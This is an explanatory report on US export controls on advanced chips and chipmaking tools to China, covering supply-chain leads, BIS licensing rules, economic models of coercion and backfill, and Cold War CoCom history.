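# Chip export controls and the technological lead: what happens when allies or the target country's own firms catch up

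## What chip export controls are and which countries make what

An export control is a legal restriction on selling certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign buyers. Governments apply them to weapons and to dual-use products, which have both civilian and military uses. Advanced computer chips are dual-use because the processors that train a commercial chatbot can also run weapons simulations. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips and the machines that make them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), US officials want to keep the American lead in advanced chips and AI and to slow China's development of rival capabilities.

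The country that imposes a control is the controlling state, and the country it wants to hold back is the target. A control deprives the target only of products it cannot buy elsewhere or make itself. If a Dutch or Japanese company offers an equivalent machine, or a Chinese company learns to build one, American firms lose a customer and the American ban does little to hold China back. How well American controls work therefore depends on how far ahead American products are at each step of chipmaking, and on what the other countries with leading products choose to do.

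### Making a chip

A chip is a small piece of silicon carrying circuits built from transistors, which are microscopic electrical switches. The largest AI processors have more than a hundred billion transistors. Engineers lay out the circuit with electronic design automation (EDA) software and send the finished design to a factory, or fab, which often belongs to another company. A fab that makes other firms' designs is called a foundry.

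The fab builds the circuit in layers on a polished disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a deposition tool lays down a thin film, and a coating tool spreads a light-sensitive chemical, photoresist, over it. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto the resist, and an etching tool cuts away the film wherever the resist no longer protects it. Inspection tools check for faults, and the cycle repeats dozens of times.

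Lithography limits how fine a chip's features can be. Most lithography machines print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, but the most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose shorter wavelength can print finer lines. A fab with only DUV machines can still produce very fine patterns by printing and etching the same layer several times (multi-patterning), but each extra pass takes machine time and adds chances for error.

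The last step is packaging, in which a factory cuts the wafer into separate chips, tests them and mounts them with their connections. Packaging matters more for AI processors than it used to because they need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor so that it does not sit idle waiting for data. Some experts cited by the Congressional Research Service regard HBM as a chokepoint for China, meaning a product with so few suppliers that they can cut a buyer off.

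Two terms describe how good a fab is. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometres: 14, 7, 3 and so on. The number once corresponded to a physical dimension and is now only a label, but a smaller number still means more transistors in the same area. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Suppose a fab spends $10,000 on processing a wafer with room for 100 chips. Each good chip costs $125 if 80 of them work and $500 if only 20 do. The lower yield also requires roughly four times as many machines for the same output, since a million good chips take 50,000 wafers instead of 12,500. A country can therefore close the research gap, meaning its engineers can design a chip and show it working, well before it closes the production gap, meaning it can make that chip in quantity at a bearable cost.

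### Which country leads at which step

No country does all of this at the highest level. In 2026 the leads lie roughly as follows.

| Step | Leading country | Main firms |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI processors | United States | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom |
| Design software | United States | Synopsys, Cadence |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | ASML |
| Deposition and etching tools | United States, with Japan close behind | Applied Materials, Lam Research; Tokyo Electron |
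| Inspection tools | United States | KLA |
| Coating and cleaning tools | Japan | Tokyo Electron, SCREEN |
| Photoresist and blank wafers | Japan | Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR, Shin-Etsu |
| Manufacture of the most advanced processors | Taiwan | TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung |

The later controls depend most on the machines in the table. In a 2022 report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Andre Barbe and Will Hunt listed the ten largest toolmakers by revenue, of which four were American, four Japanese and two Dutch. The United States and Japan tied as the largest exporters of such equipment in 2020. The list of toolmakers predates much of the recent growth of Chinese firms. ASML, one of the ten, was the only company selling EUV machines.

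Nvidia, in California, designed the H200, an AI processor that figures in the most recent US rules. TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan with Dutch lithography machines and American and Japanese tools, and the memory beside the processor comes largely from South Korea. Washington has firm control over Nvidia but not over ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan or SK Hynix in South Korea, which answer first to their own governments. Those three companies sell things a Chinese fab would need to build a substitute for the H200, so the United States relies on other countries' technological leads when it tries to keep China from making advanced chips.

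China holds some leads too, mainly in raw materials and magnets. In May 2025 Washington told suppliers of chip design software that they would need licences to sell in China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after Beijing agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Lists, licences and blacklists

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the American system. Its Commerce Control List describes controlled products by their technical characteristics. A company must apply for a licence to ship a listed product to a restricted destination, and BIS publishes in advance how it will treat applications. It almost always refuses a licence under a "presumption of denial", but may grant one under case-by-case review.

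In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made chips at the level of Nvidia's H200 eligible for case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of denial, when exported from the United States to China. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and exchange data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The exporter must also certify that its sales to China will not exceed half the volume it ships to American users, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. Shipments of the same chips to China from any other country remain under the presumption of denial.

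Numerical limits like these encourage chipmakers to design products that fall just below them. When BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 in October 2022, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had the speed of the links between chips cut to 400 gigabytes per second. A year later BIS changed the measure to cover both, and Nvidia announced the weaker H20.

BIS also restricts particular buyers, whatever rules apply to their country. Organisations on its Entity List need a licence for products that other buyers might obtain freely, and some face stricter terms than others. After BIS listed SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, in 2020, it applied its policy of denying licences only to items "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nanometres and below, as CSET notes. SMIC could therefore keep buying much of what it needed to make older generations of chips.

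Companies can get around a blacklist of names by reorganising. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, sold its phone business Honor to a consortium backed by the Chinese state in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which went back to buying from American suppliers. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would have narrowed this gap by extending the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that BIS would add holdings together, so a 30% stake held by one listed firm and a 20% stake held by another would be enough. BIS suspended the rule within weeks, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Washington and Beijing have extended their trade truce to the same date.

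### Two rules that reach goods made abroad

Controls limited to exports from US soil would miss many goods, even from American companies. Applied Materials, the largest US toolmaker, does about half of its manufacturing in Singapore. CSET found that the three largest US toolmakers had each told investors they could, if necessary, supply blacklisted Chinese chipmakers from factories overseas. The United States therefore claims authority over certain goods that never enter its territory, under two rules in Part 734 of BIS's regulations, which sets out what the regulations cover.

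The de minimis rule is based on how much of a foreign-made product's value comes from controlled American content. For example, a South Korean company might sell a Chinese fab a $10 million etching machine of an advanced type on the US control list. The machine contains $2 million of American components that would themselves need a licence for China. That is 20% of its value, below the general 25% threshold for China, so under this test the company has no obligation to BIS. With $3 million of such components, the machine would exceed the threshold. For a few embargoed countries, including Iran and Cuba, the threshold is 10%, which the original machine would exceed.

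However, BIS has abolished the threshold for the advanced tools that matter most. If a listed machine bound for China contains even one American chip from the control list's electronics, computing or telecommunications categories, the whole machine comes under US jurisdiction. A controller chip that may have cost a few dollars is therefore enough to bring in our imaginary manufacturer's $10 million product.

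Suppose the company takes the hint and replaces every American part with a Korean one. The foreign direct product rule applies all the same, because under this rule BIS looks at how a thing came to exist and ignores what share of it is American. A machine of a listed type, knowingly sent to China, comes under US authority if any of these is true:

- the company made the machine directly from specified American technology or software;
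- it made the machine in a plant whose essential equipment is itself the product of such technology;
- the machine contains a component, such as a chip, that came out of a plant of that kind.

The last condition accounts for most of the rule's reach. The Korean controller chip probably came from a foundry that uses American deposition, etching or inspection tools, and testing equipment also counts as essential. A chip made that way is enough to bring the etching machine that contains it under the controls. To avoid them, the company would need chips from a fab where no essential equipment is based on American technology, and few such fabs exist.

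BIS used a version of the foreign direct product rule against Huawei in 2020, when it claimed control over chips that any foundry made for the company with American tools or software. It applied the rule to advanced AI chips in 2022, and *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applied it to chipmaking machines. The rule also covers some Nvidia products. For example, a processor that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a distributor ships straight to China is a foreign-made good, and the rule brings it under American export controls.

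Both rules turn a lead that American firms already hold, in components or in the equipment used in other countries' fabs, into legal power over third parties. That power shrinks if manufacturers find other suppliers, and Barbe and Hunt warned that over the long run such controls give foreign firms a reason to design out American technology.

BIS also relaxes its rules for allies that have their own controls. Its 2024 rule on chipmaking machines exempted countries whose controls match the American ones, so a Japanese or Dutch version of the imaginary etching machine might not need a US licence even with an American chip inside. For one class of lithography machine used in advanced chipmaking, the zero threshold does not apply if the exporting country has put the machine on its own control list. Japan did so on 23 July 2023, according to a footnote in BIS's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content*.

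Governments also coordinate export controls through multilateral regimes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons, each deal with one area. Chips and chipmaking tools fall mainly under the Wassenaar Arrangement, the voluntary successor to the Cold War committee CoCom. Its members agree on common control lists, but each decides for itself what to license. CSET found that with 42 members, including Russia, the arrangement is slow to add new controls and sometimes cannot add them at all. Singapore, Taiwan and Israel, which host important toolmaking plants, coordinate closely with the arrangement but are not members. Washington has therefore dealt directly with the governments most important to chipmaking, chiefly Japan and the Netherlands.

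### US chip controls on China since October 2022

The controls have broadened over four years, but not steadily. In 2025 and early 2026, BIS relaxed some restrictions while adding others. The dates up to September 2025 come from the Congressional Research Service. The main source for the November 2026 remote-access rule is *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

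- October 2022: BIS restricted advanced AI chips and certain chipmaking tools, and widened the foreign direct product rule to match.
- January 2023: BIS extended these controls to Macau.
- October 2023: BIS changed its performance thresholds to catch Nvidia's A800 and H800, and revised its controls on tools.
- December 2024: BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools and blacklisted 140 more entities.
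- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into three tiers.
- Spring 2025: BIS required a licence for Nvidia's H20 and announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- August 2025: BIS approved sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government.
- September 2025: BIS withdrew the standing authorisations of Samsung's and SK Hynix's fabs in China, effective at the end of the year, and issued the Affiliates Rule.
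- November 2025: BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule.
- January 2026: BIS opened H200-class chips to case-by-case review for China.
- November 2026: BIS required licences for chips bound for data centres, anywhere in the world, that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, and formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule.
- December 2026: the Affiliates Rule remained suspended, and BIS was taking public comments on the remote-access rule until 19 January 2027.

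Unlike earlier rules, the November 2026 rule covers chips that need never enter China. Chinese companies had been renting time on American processors in third countries, and BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop buyers from getting around the existing restrictions that way. The requirement applies once a data centre, or a linked group of them, gives companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP, which is about 570 chips at the ceiling set in January. BIS also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, but excluded buyers with American parent companies. It allowed no de minimis threshold for American chips inside foreign-made servers.

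## The argument that a control works only while its author holds a lead

In the *Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, Congress warned that controls the United States imposes alone on items widely available from foreign suppliers "generally are less effective in preventing end-users from acquiring those items". It also declared that national security requires American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing, and required officials to keep checking that controls do not erode that leadership. The law therefore treats controls as dependent on a lead and capable of damaging it.

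CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, argued that the United States had designed its controls for an era of overwhelming technological dominance and often used them as if that era had never ended. The full argument behind this complaint has five premises:

1. A control denies the target only the difference between the controlled item and the best substitute it can get.
2. Substitutes improve as firms in allied countries, or in the target itself, catch up.
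3. Allied governments join a control partly because their industries depend on the leader's technology, so their cooperation weakens as they catch up.
4. All this happens within the period in which the controlling state needs its advantage.
5. Controls may hasten the process by giving others a reason to do without the leader.

People disagree mostly about how large these effects are and how soon they arrive, partly because they measure different kinds of lead.

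### Measuring a lead

The research gap between two countries usually closes before the production gap, and some technologies have hardly any production gap. The United States once classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the knowledge spread through academic publications and open-source software, and Washington had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000. Anyone who had the method could run it, since copying software costs almost nothing. By contrast, a competitor who obtains a chip design still needs the machines, materials and years of practice to manufacture it, so a control on chips can keep working after the design is no longer secret.

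Which gap matters depends on what the target wants the chips for. An air force that needs a few thousand guidance chips can tolerate very low yields because price hardly matters to it. A company that trains and runs large AI models may need hundreds of thousands of processors, so a working laboratory sample is nearly useless to it. The same American lead could therefore hold back Chinese AI companies while doing little to hinder Chinese missile production.

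A lead can also be measured in years or as a ratio of performance, and the two can move in opposite directions. If the best chips double in performance every T years, the leader's chips are 2^(L/T) times as fast as those of a country L years behind.

| Target's lag | Leader's advantage if the frontier doubles every two years | Leader's advantage if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 8 times | 64 times |
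| 4 years | 4 times | 16 times |
| 2 years | 2 times | 4 times |

Suppose the performance of leading chips doubles every two years and the target country is six years behind, so the leader's chips are 8 times as good. If the target cuts its lag to four years, the leader's advantage falls to 4 times. But if performance has doubled every year over those four years, the advantage grows to 16 times even though the lag is shorter.

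The computing power a country's fabs add is the number of chips they make multiplied by the performance of each chip. If a target country's chips have a quarter of the performance of the leader's, and its fabs make a quarter as many, it adds one sixteenth as much computing power as the leader. It could match the leader by making sixteen times as many chips as it does now, if it had the machines, the yield and the electricity.

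Del Sozzo et al. (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, treat the effect of the American controls as the performance gap that results from denying a buyer some of Nvidia's processors. By this measure, a fixed ceiling on exports gets stricter over time without being amended. If frontier performance doubles every two years, a chip that matches the frontier today will have a quarter of the frontier's performance in four years. If BIS never raised the ceiling, Chinese buyers of American chips would fall steadily further behind.

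None of these measures shows how much of a lag the control caused. In 1986 the CIA estimated that the Soviet chip industry trailed the American one by eight to nine years, according to *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, published by AFSA, the American diplomats' professional association. The agency called export controls only "possibly" a factor and put more of the blame on Soviet production and management. Finding a control's effect would require comparing the actual lag with the lag that would have existed without the control, which nobody can observe.

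### Substitutes that are scarce or expensive

Even when a foreign product is just as good as the restricted one, an export control may still limit what its target can buy if the substitute is scarce. Suppose a Chinese chipmaker wants 100 etching machines a year and American firms may no longer sell them. If a Korean company makes an equally good machine but can build only 20 a year, the chipmaker goes without 80 machines a year until the Korean company expands its factory. A substitute can also cost more, or take engineers months to fit into an existing production line.

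People who accept the argument can answer by defining the best substitute as the best product the target can get in the quantity it needs, at a price it can pay, by the time it needs it. US law has officials consider quantity as well as quality before they find that an item is available abroad. The premise survives this change, but a foreign prototype no longer counts against a control unless foreign factories can supply the product on those terms.

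Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Act of 2018*, warned Congress that controls on items available from foreign sources might be ineffective and put American companies at a disadvantage. In the example, the Korean company gets 20 orders that would have gone to an American competitor, along with the money to build a larger factory.

### One indispensable input

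A target country that has mastered all but one of the steps in making a chip still cannot make the chip. The Netherlands does not lead the world in chipmaking generally, but a fab that wants an EUV machine has to buy it from ASML, a Dutch company. A controlling state might likewise lose its lead in nearly every product and keep its leverage through one.

American policy relies on this idea. According to Dallas (2024), a professor at Union College, its central assumption is that dominance in a few specialised areas, measured by market share, creates chokepoints that Washington can use as weapons. But market share can mislead. One firm may hold 90% of a market because it is slightly cheaper than a rival that could easily expand, while another may hold 30% of a broad market and be the only maker of the model a particular customer needs.

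Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, combine both considerations in a formula. They calculate how much the price of a bundle of foreign inputs rises, from the buyer's point of view, when one state withholds the part it controls. If ω is the share withheld, and σ measures how easily one country's version replaces another's, the price rises by a factor of

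(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1)).

The paper sets σ at 6 for ordinary goods. Withholding half the bundle then raises its price by 15%, withholding 90% raises it by 58%, and withholding 99% raises it by 151%. Going from 90% to 99% therefore adds more to the price than withholding the first 90%. The paper sets σ at 1.78 for financial services, which have poor alternatives, and withholding 90% makes that bundle about 19 times as expensive. The most specialised chipmaking machines are probably closer to financial services than to ordinary goods, although the paper gives no figure for them.

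The formula supports the view that one input can give great leverage, but it also implies that the leverage is easily lost. If independent suppliers grow from 1% of the market to 10%, the price rise in the example for ordinary goods falls from 151% to 58%, so a fairly small competitor can remove most of the threat. CEPA's *H200: A Perspective on Export Control Failures* argues that American officials have often misjudged when such competitors will appear, and traces their habit of underestimating other nations' ability to find substitutes to the 1980s.

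However, Clayton and colleagues assume constant prices, so a buyer who loses one supplier can get as much as it likes from the others at the old price. That is reasonable for a small country, but a buyer as large as China would run into the problem of the Korean etching machines, because a supplier with 10% of the market could not quickly serve all of it.

### Why allies join

An ally's cooperation matters only if its firms could otherwise supply the target, which means they have already caught up in the product concerned. For example, Washington does not need a promise to restrict lithography machines from a country that makes none. If a capable ally joins a control because it depends on American technology, it must depend on something other than the product itself, such as components or design software. As the ally's firms replace those American inputs, they have less to lose by defying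 Washington, and they can still win the customers that American firms have given up. Economists call these replacement sales backfill.

However, a coalition can have a lead that none of its members has alone. Clayton and colleagues compare the power of the United States with that of a group including the euro area, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The group often controls more than 80% or 90% of the foreign financial services that a country buys, and has much more power than the United States alone. On this view, an ally's progress can help, because a better Japanese chipmaking machine adds to the joint lead as long as Japan cooperates. *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy centre, assesses the imposing country on both its control over the supply chain and its cooperation with other states.

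A joint lead is harder to keep than a national one, because every member must keep choosing to maintain it. CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western states coordinated their controls, worked under highly favourable conditions, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), but its members still mistrusted and envied one another and broke the rules. Frustrated with the enforcement, Washington also imposed controls on its allies' trade, which led to political crises in its alliances. Today the costs of controls fall unevenly among the allies. Sojun Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States must acknowledge and offset the harm to allied economies if it wants their support to last.

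Fear of the target can also hold a coalition together. A government that worries about Chinese military power has its own reason to withhold advanced machines, and that reason remains even if its firms catch up with American ones. But Chorzempa (2020), of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, doubted that controls would work if they were meant to hold back China's broader technological development, or were trade policy in disguise, because other countries were unlikely to share those goals. A shared fear might support a narrow ban on military technology. For a broader ban, Washington would have to rely more on payment or on pressure, which is more effective when allies depend on American technology.

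### A model of threats and their limits

Clayton and colleagues analyse that pressure with a model of a dominant state, or hegemon, and the foreign firms that buy from it. Their worked example is financial services, but the logic also fits a South Korean toolmaker. Suppose the toolmaker earns a profit of $100 million a year using American components and could earn $70 million using the best alternatives. Washington threatens to cut off the components unless the company stops selling to China. The company will comply if its Chinese sales bring in less than $30 million of that profit, and refuse if they bring in more. Washington's power over the company is worth $30 million, the difference between its profit with American components and without them.

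Events in the model take place in three stages:

1. Each government sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions for its own firms, which it cannot change later.
2. The hegemon makes foreign firms a take-it-or-leave-it offer. They must hand over money or change what they buy, or else lose access to its inputs.
3. Firms produce and sell.

The economists solve the model backwards. In the second stage the hegemon demands as much as each firm will bear, so the toolmaker ends up no better off than if it had given up American parts and earned $70 million. The Korean government can foresee in the first stage that Washington will take any extra the company earns with American parts, so it gains by improving the company's alternatives instead. If subsidies raise the company's earnings without American parts to $90 million, Washington can demand a sacrifice of at most $10 million, and can no longer make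 the company give up $20 million of Chinese business, as it could have before.

In the simplest version of the model, every foreign government goes further and bars its firms from the hegemon's service completely, because the domestic alternative improves as more domestic firms use it. The hegemon loses all its power. Each country also ends up worse off than it would have been with no hegemon, because they have all given up the benefits of a large shared system.

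The hegemon can do better by limiting its demands. Suppose Washington credibly promises never to demand more than a tenth of the $100 million. The toolmaker keeps $90 million by staying with American parts, Seoul has less reason to pay for an alternative, and Washington gets $10 million instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues prove that, when there are many countries, a hegemon gains by committing to take a small enough share. For export controls, this would mean a narrow, predictable policy could preserve American influence over allies longer than a broad one.

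The model has one hegemon that never loses its position. It covers a medium run in which firms can switch between existing suppliers but nobody can build a new industry after a threat is made. It therefore explains why countries prepare alternatives but not how quickly they succeed. A more general version produces a tendency towards separation instead of a complete break.

The hegemon also wants its threats to produce concessions. This describes Washington's dealings with ASML or Tokyo Electron better than its dealings with China, because a ban meant to keep the best processors out of China is not meant to win concessions from it. The description fits China better in 2025, when the two governments bargained over chip design software and rare earth magnets.

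In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), the same three economists consider whether a hegemon should threaten foreign firms or their governments. A firm counts only its private costs, so it may make a concession that is worth far more to the hegemon than to the firm. A government is harder to exploit in this way, but it can influence domestic companies that the hegemon cannot reach. Washington puts pressure on firms through the foreign direct product rule and on governments through its talks with The Hague and Tokyo.

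### Controls that speed up the rival

The target country has the same incentive to find alternatives, and it is stronger there because the supply has already stopped. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned that restricting China's access to AI chips would strengthen the economic case for a supply chain that does not depend on the United States. Building one would be extremely difficult, but it could eventually result in two separate supply chains and give Washington less say over how computing power is used.

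Jiho Yoon and colleagues modelled the problem as a game in a 2026 paper. According to the summary in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), overly strict controls can backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country, while lenient ones allow persistent evasion; the most effective controls combine calibrated enforcement with compliance costs that firms can manage.

Suppose the target country wants 500,000 AI chips, which cost $20,000 each on the open market, or $10 billion in total. It could instead smuggle them or build its own chip industry. Building the industry would cost $15 billion, plus $20,000 per chip, for a total of $25 billion.

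Under a lax control, bribes, middlemen and occasional seizures add $5,000 to the price of each smuggled chip. The target smuggles all 500,000 for $12.5 billion, and the control achieves little. A very strict control adds $40,000 per chip. Smuggling would then cost $30 billion, so the target builds its own industry for $25 billion and no longer needs the foreign chips. If enforcement adds slightly less than $30,000 per chip, smuggling remains slightly cheaper than building. The target then pays almost two and a half times the $20,000 open-market price and still has no industry of its own.

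Such a middle course exists only if the rival's investment in its own technology depends on how strict the controls are. The controlling state also has to know roughly what the alternatives cost. The example leaves out time. Under the strict control, the target would have few chips during the years it took to build its industry, and that delay might be the policy's whole purpose.

China probably does not decide on cost alone. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, points out that China has long pursued "indigenous innovation" and less dependence on American technology. If Beijing would have paid for a domestic chip industry anyway, softer controls would produce less restraint than the game suggests. But American pressure has also grown. By CSIS's count, the United States added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to its Entity List from 2014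 to 2018 and 264 in 2024, many of them for getting around controls on Russia. Chinese managers who once preferred American suppliers have had more reason each year to wonder whether their own companies will be listed next.

A control can also draw new suppliers into the market. *A Model of the Chip War* (Kyungtae Park, 2021) describes a state that blocks the target's access to a chokepoint, making it worthwhile for less productive firms to enter. Unless almost all the old and new suppliers cooperate, the sanction fails and helps foreign firms at the expense of the state's own. The new suppliers' products can be worse than the ones they replace, as long as they are the best available to the target.

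The evidence on how controls affect innovation is mixed. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, found that Chinese firms affected by a 2007 American rule raised their research spending by 49.1% and their patenting by 41.3%. But Ma, Wang and Zhu, in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, conclude from a model estimated on trade and patent citations that American controls slow technological progress in both countries. In their model, China receives much less knowledge from abroad, and American research and development declines. Both findings may be right, because firms that can no longer buy the best foreign equipment may do more research and still learn less. If progress slows in both countries, the effect on China's lag depends on which slows more.

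Firms in the target country may also respond by expanding production capacity instead of research. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of certain materials to South Korea. Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026), in *Firm Responses to Export Controls*, found that Korean firms capable of making the materials did not increase their research spending but did add tangible assets, which include buildings and machines. This would be expected if the firms already knew how to make the materials but lacked the capacity. Korean subsidies for local production make it hard to isolate the effect of the controls, but where the research gap is small, a control may mainly prompt the target to close the production gap.

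### How long the delay must last

A control that eventually fails can still have been worth imposing, depending on whether the target catches up before or after the years when the controlling state most needs its lead.

Suppose a target that can buy chips freely abroad would need ten years to build an adequate chip industry, and that a ban shortens whatever time remains by 30% because money and customers move to domestic suppliers. A state that imposes the ban today deprives the target of chips for seven years. If it waits five years, the ban deprives the target for only three and a half years, ending eight and a half years from now.

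If the decisive years are the next three or four, the state should impose the ban now, even though doing so will have created a competitor by year seven. If they come around year eight, an early ban will have failed by then, while a later one will still be working. But waiting gives the target five years to stockpile chips and machines. If the decisive years come after year ten, neither ban helps.

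The value of a delay also depends on how likely a conflict is. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) model a technological leader and a laggard who each divide their resources between production and weapons. Sharing technology can make the laggard more productive, but the laggard can use the gains to arm. Whether a transfer is worthwhile depends partly on the initial technology gap and on how likely the two are to fight. A leader who expects peace has less reason to restrict technology for the sake of a delay of any length.

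The case for a short delay is strongest for AI. If AI systems soon do much of the work of improving AI, a country with several times its rival's computing power might turn a brief lead into a lasting one, and a control that held for five years could be enough. Someone who expects decades of ordinary industrial competition would give more weight to the lost customers and the new competitors. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a CSIS study whose researchers warned that Chinese firms' efforts to design out American parts, or design around the rules, could make controls "less effective as a longer-term barrier". That would be a serious problem if the controls had to work into the 2040s, but perhaps a tolerable one if they were needed only for the next few years.

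Ansari roughly estimates that the concentration of advanced chipmaking will give governments enough leverage to get monitoring devices built into chips until about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one. The pessimistic date also assumes that developers will learn to train AI models across many scattered sites. One specialist Ansari cites describes Chinese manufacturing as "generations behind" in areas such as EUV lithography, while another reports that Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Both can be true, since a fab without EUV machines can still produce a competitive chip by multi-patterning if someone is willing to pay for it.

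## Computers and machine tools under Western controls, 1949 to 2002

CoCom provides the longest record for testing the argument. From 1949 to 1994 its members restricted sales to the Soviet bloc and China, and during that time the United States went from dominating nearly every advanced industry to sharing most of them with West German and Japanese competitors. In the 1990s Washington also tried to keep the most powerful computers from Russia, China and several other countries, but it largely gave up while American firms were still the leading suppliers.

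### Lists and vetoes

CoCom was not based on a treaty. Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno explain in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that it remained a "gentlemen's agreement" because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. By 1989 it had seventeen members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Their delegates met in Paris to negotiate lists of controlled goods, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machines, and each government enforced the lists through its own licensing office.

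A French company that wanted to sell a listed computer to a Polish hospital had to apply to the French government. French officials could approve sales of the least sensitive goods themselves, under what CoCom called national discretion. For anything more advanced, they had to ask the other members for an exception, and any member could block the sale.

Adding an item to the lists or removing one also required unanimity. In 1987 a panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, examined the effects in *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, a chapter of the study *Balancing the National Interest*. The panel, which included a former defence secretary and a former air force chief of staff, accepted that new controls needed everyone's consent but objected to the same rule for removals. One government could keep an item on the list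 after the others had stopped believing in the control, and the others would then accept it officially but enforce it laxly. Since the United States typically wanted longer lists than its partners, the rule mostly helped Washington.

Members made heavy use of exceptions. During the détente of the 1970s, they requested thousands of exceptions a year, and the United States consistently made more than half of the requests. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets precision ball-bearing machines that probably helped them improve the guidance of their ballistic missiles.

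The allies stayed in the arrangement for several reasons. In the early years they needed American aid, and the Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end it for any country that knowingly let strategic goods reach the Soviet bloc, although presidents granted exceptions instead of cutting off allies. Their industries also bought American machines, components and designs, and Washington claimed the right to control what the buyers did with them. The allies had their own fears of the Soviet bloc, which crises over Berlin and Cuba sustained. Staying in also cost them fairly little, because the Warsaw Pact countries never accounted for more than a tenth of the members' trade.

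### The American lead narrows

In 1976 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, considered how the United States should protect its technological superiority. J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, chaired it. The Defense Science Board (1976) concluded that control of design and manufacturing know-how was "absolutely vital". A country that buys a complete computer factory, with training and manuals, may learn to make its own computers instead of just acquiring a finished one. The task force therefore wanted officials to worry less about routine product sales and more about factories, test equipment and technical exchanges. It also wanted them to concentrate on revolutionary technologies instead of slowly improving ones, in effect to protect the production gap.

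The Pentagon turned this advice into the Militarily Critical Technologies List, which by the mid-1980s ran to 800 classified pages. *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, another chapter of the National Academies' 1987 study, found Bucy's criteria attractive in theory but extremely difficult to apply, because people disagreed about which know-how was "critical" or "revolutionary". The criteria also tended to widen the controls, because military and civilian products often depend on the same know-how, even when officials can tell the products apart.

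A further difficulty by the 1980s was that much of the know-how was no longer American. In the National Academies' *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel*, the panel told Washington to stop assuming it held a monopoly on nearly all the dual-use technologies needed for the most advanced weapons. A later National Academies study, *The Emerging Global Technical Enterprise*, described the technology gap with Western Europe and Japan as virtually gone.

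One American company gave the panel a detailed chronology of a licence application. In March 1983 it applied to sell a $450,000 nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer, an instrument for analysing chemical samples, to a medical research institute in Eastern Europe. American firms had pioneered the technology, but German and Japanese companies by then held two-thirds of the world market. The instrument itself was not on the US control list, but it needed a licence because it contained microprocessors and disk drives of types that factories in several countries made by the million. The US government approved the sale after 910 days, during which a German competitor sold several similar systems to Soviet bloc customers.

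American parts inside allied products gave Washington less leverage than its regulations implied. A foreign company that wanted to resell controlled American goods was supposed to ask the US government first, but American companies and their foreign affiliates submitted about 90% of such applications by value. The National Academies panel inferred that independent foreign firms either did not know the rules or did not take them seriously, and most CoCom governments refused to help enforce them. Stricter rules also drove some foreign partners away. In 1985 the Commerce Department required foreign distributors of some American goods to keep records that US officials could inspect. In a survey a year later, American licence holders reported that 32% of their approved foreign distributors had dropped off their licences. The cost of compliance, or a refusal to comply, accounted for 40% of these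 losses.

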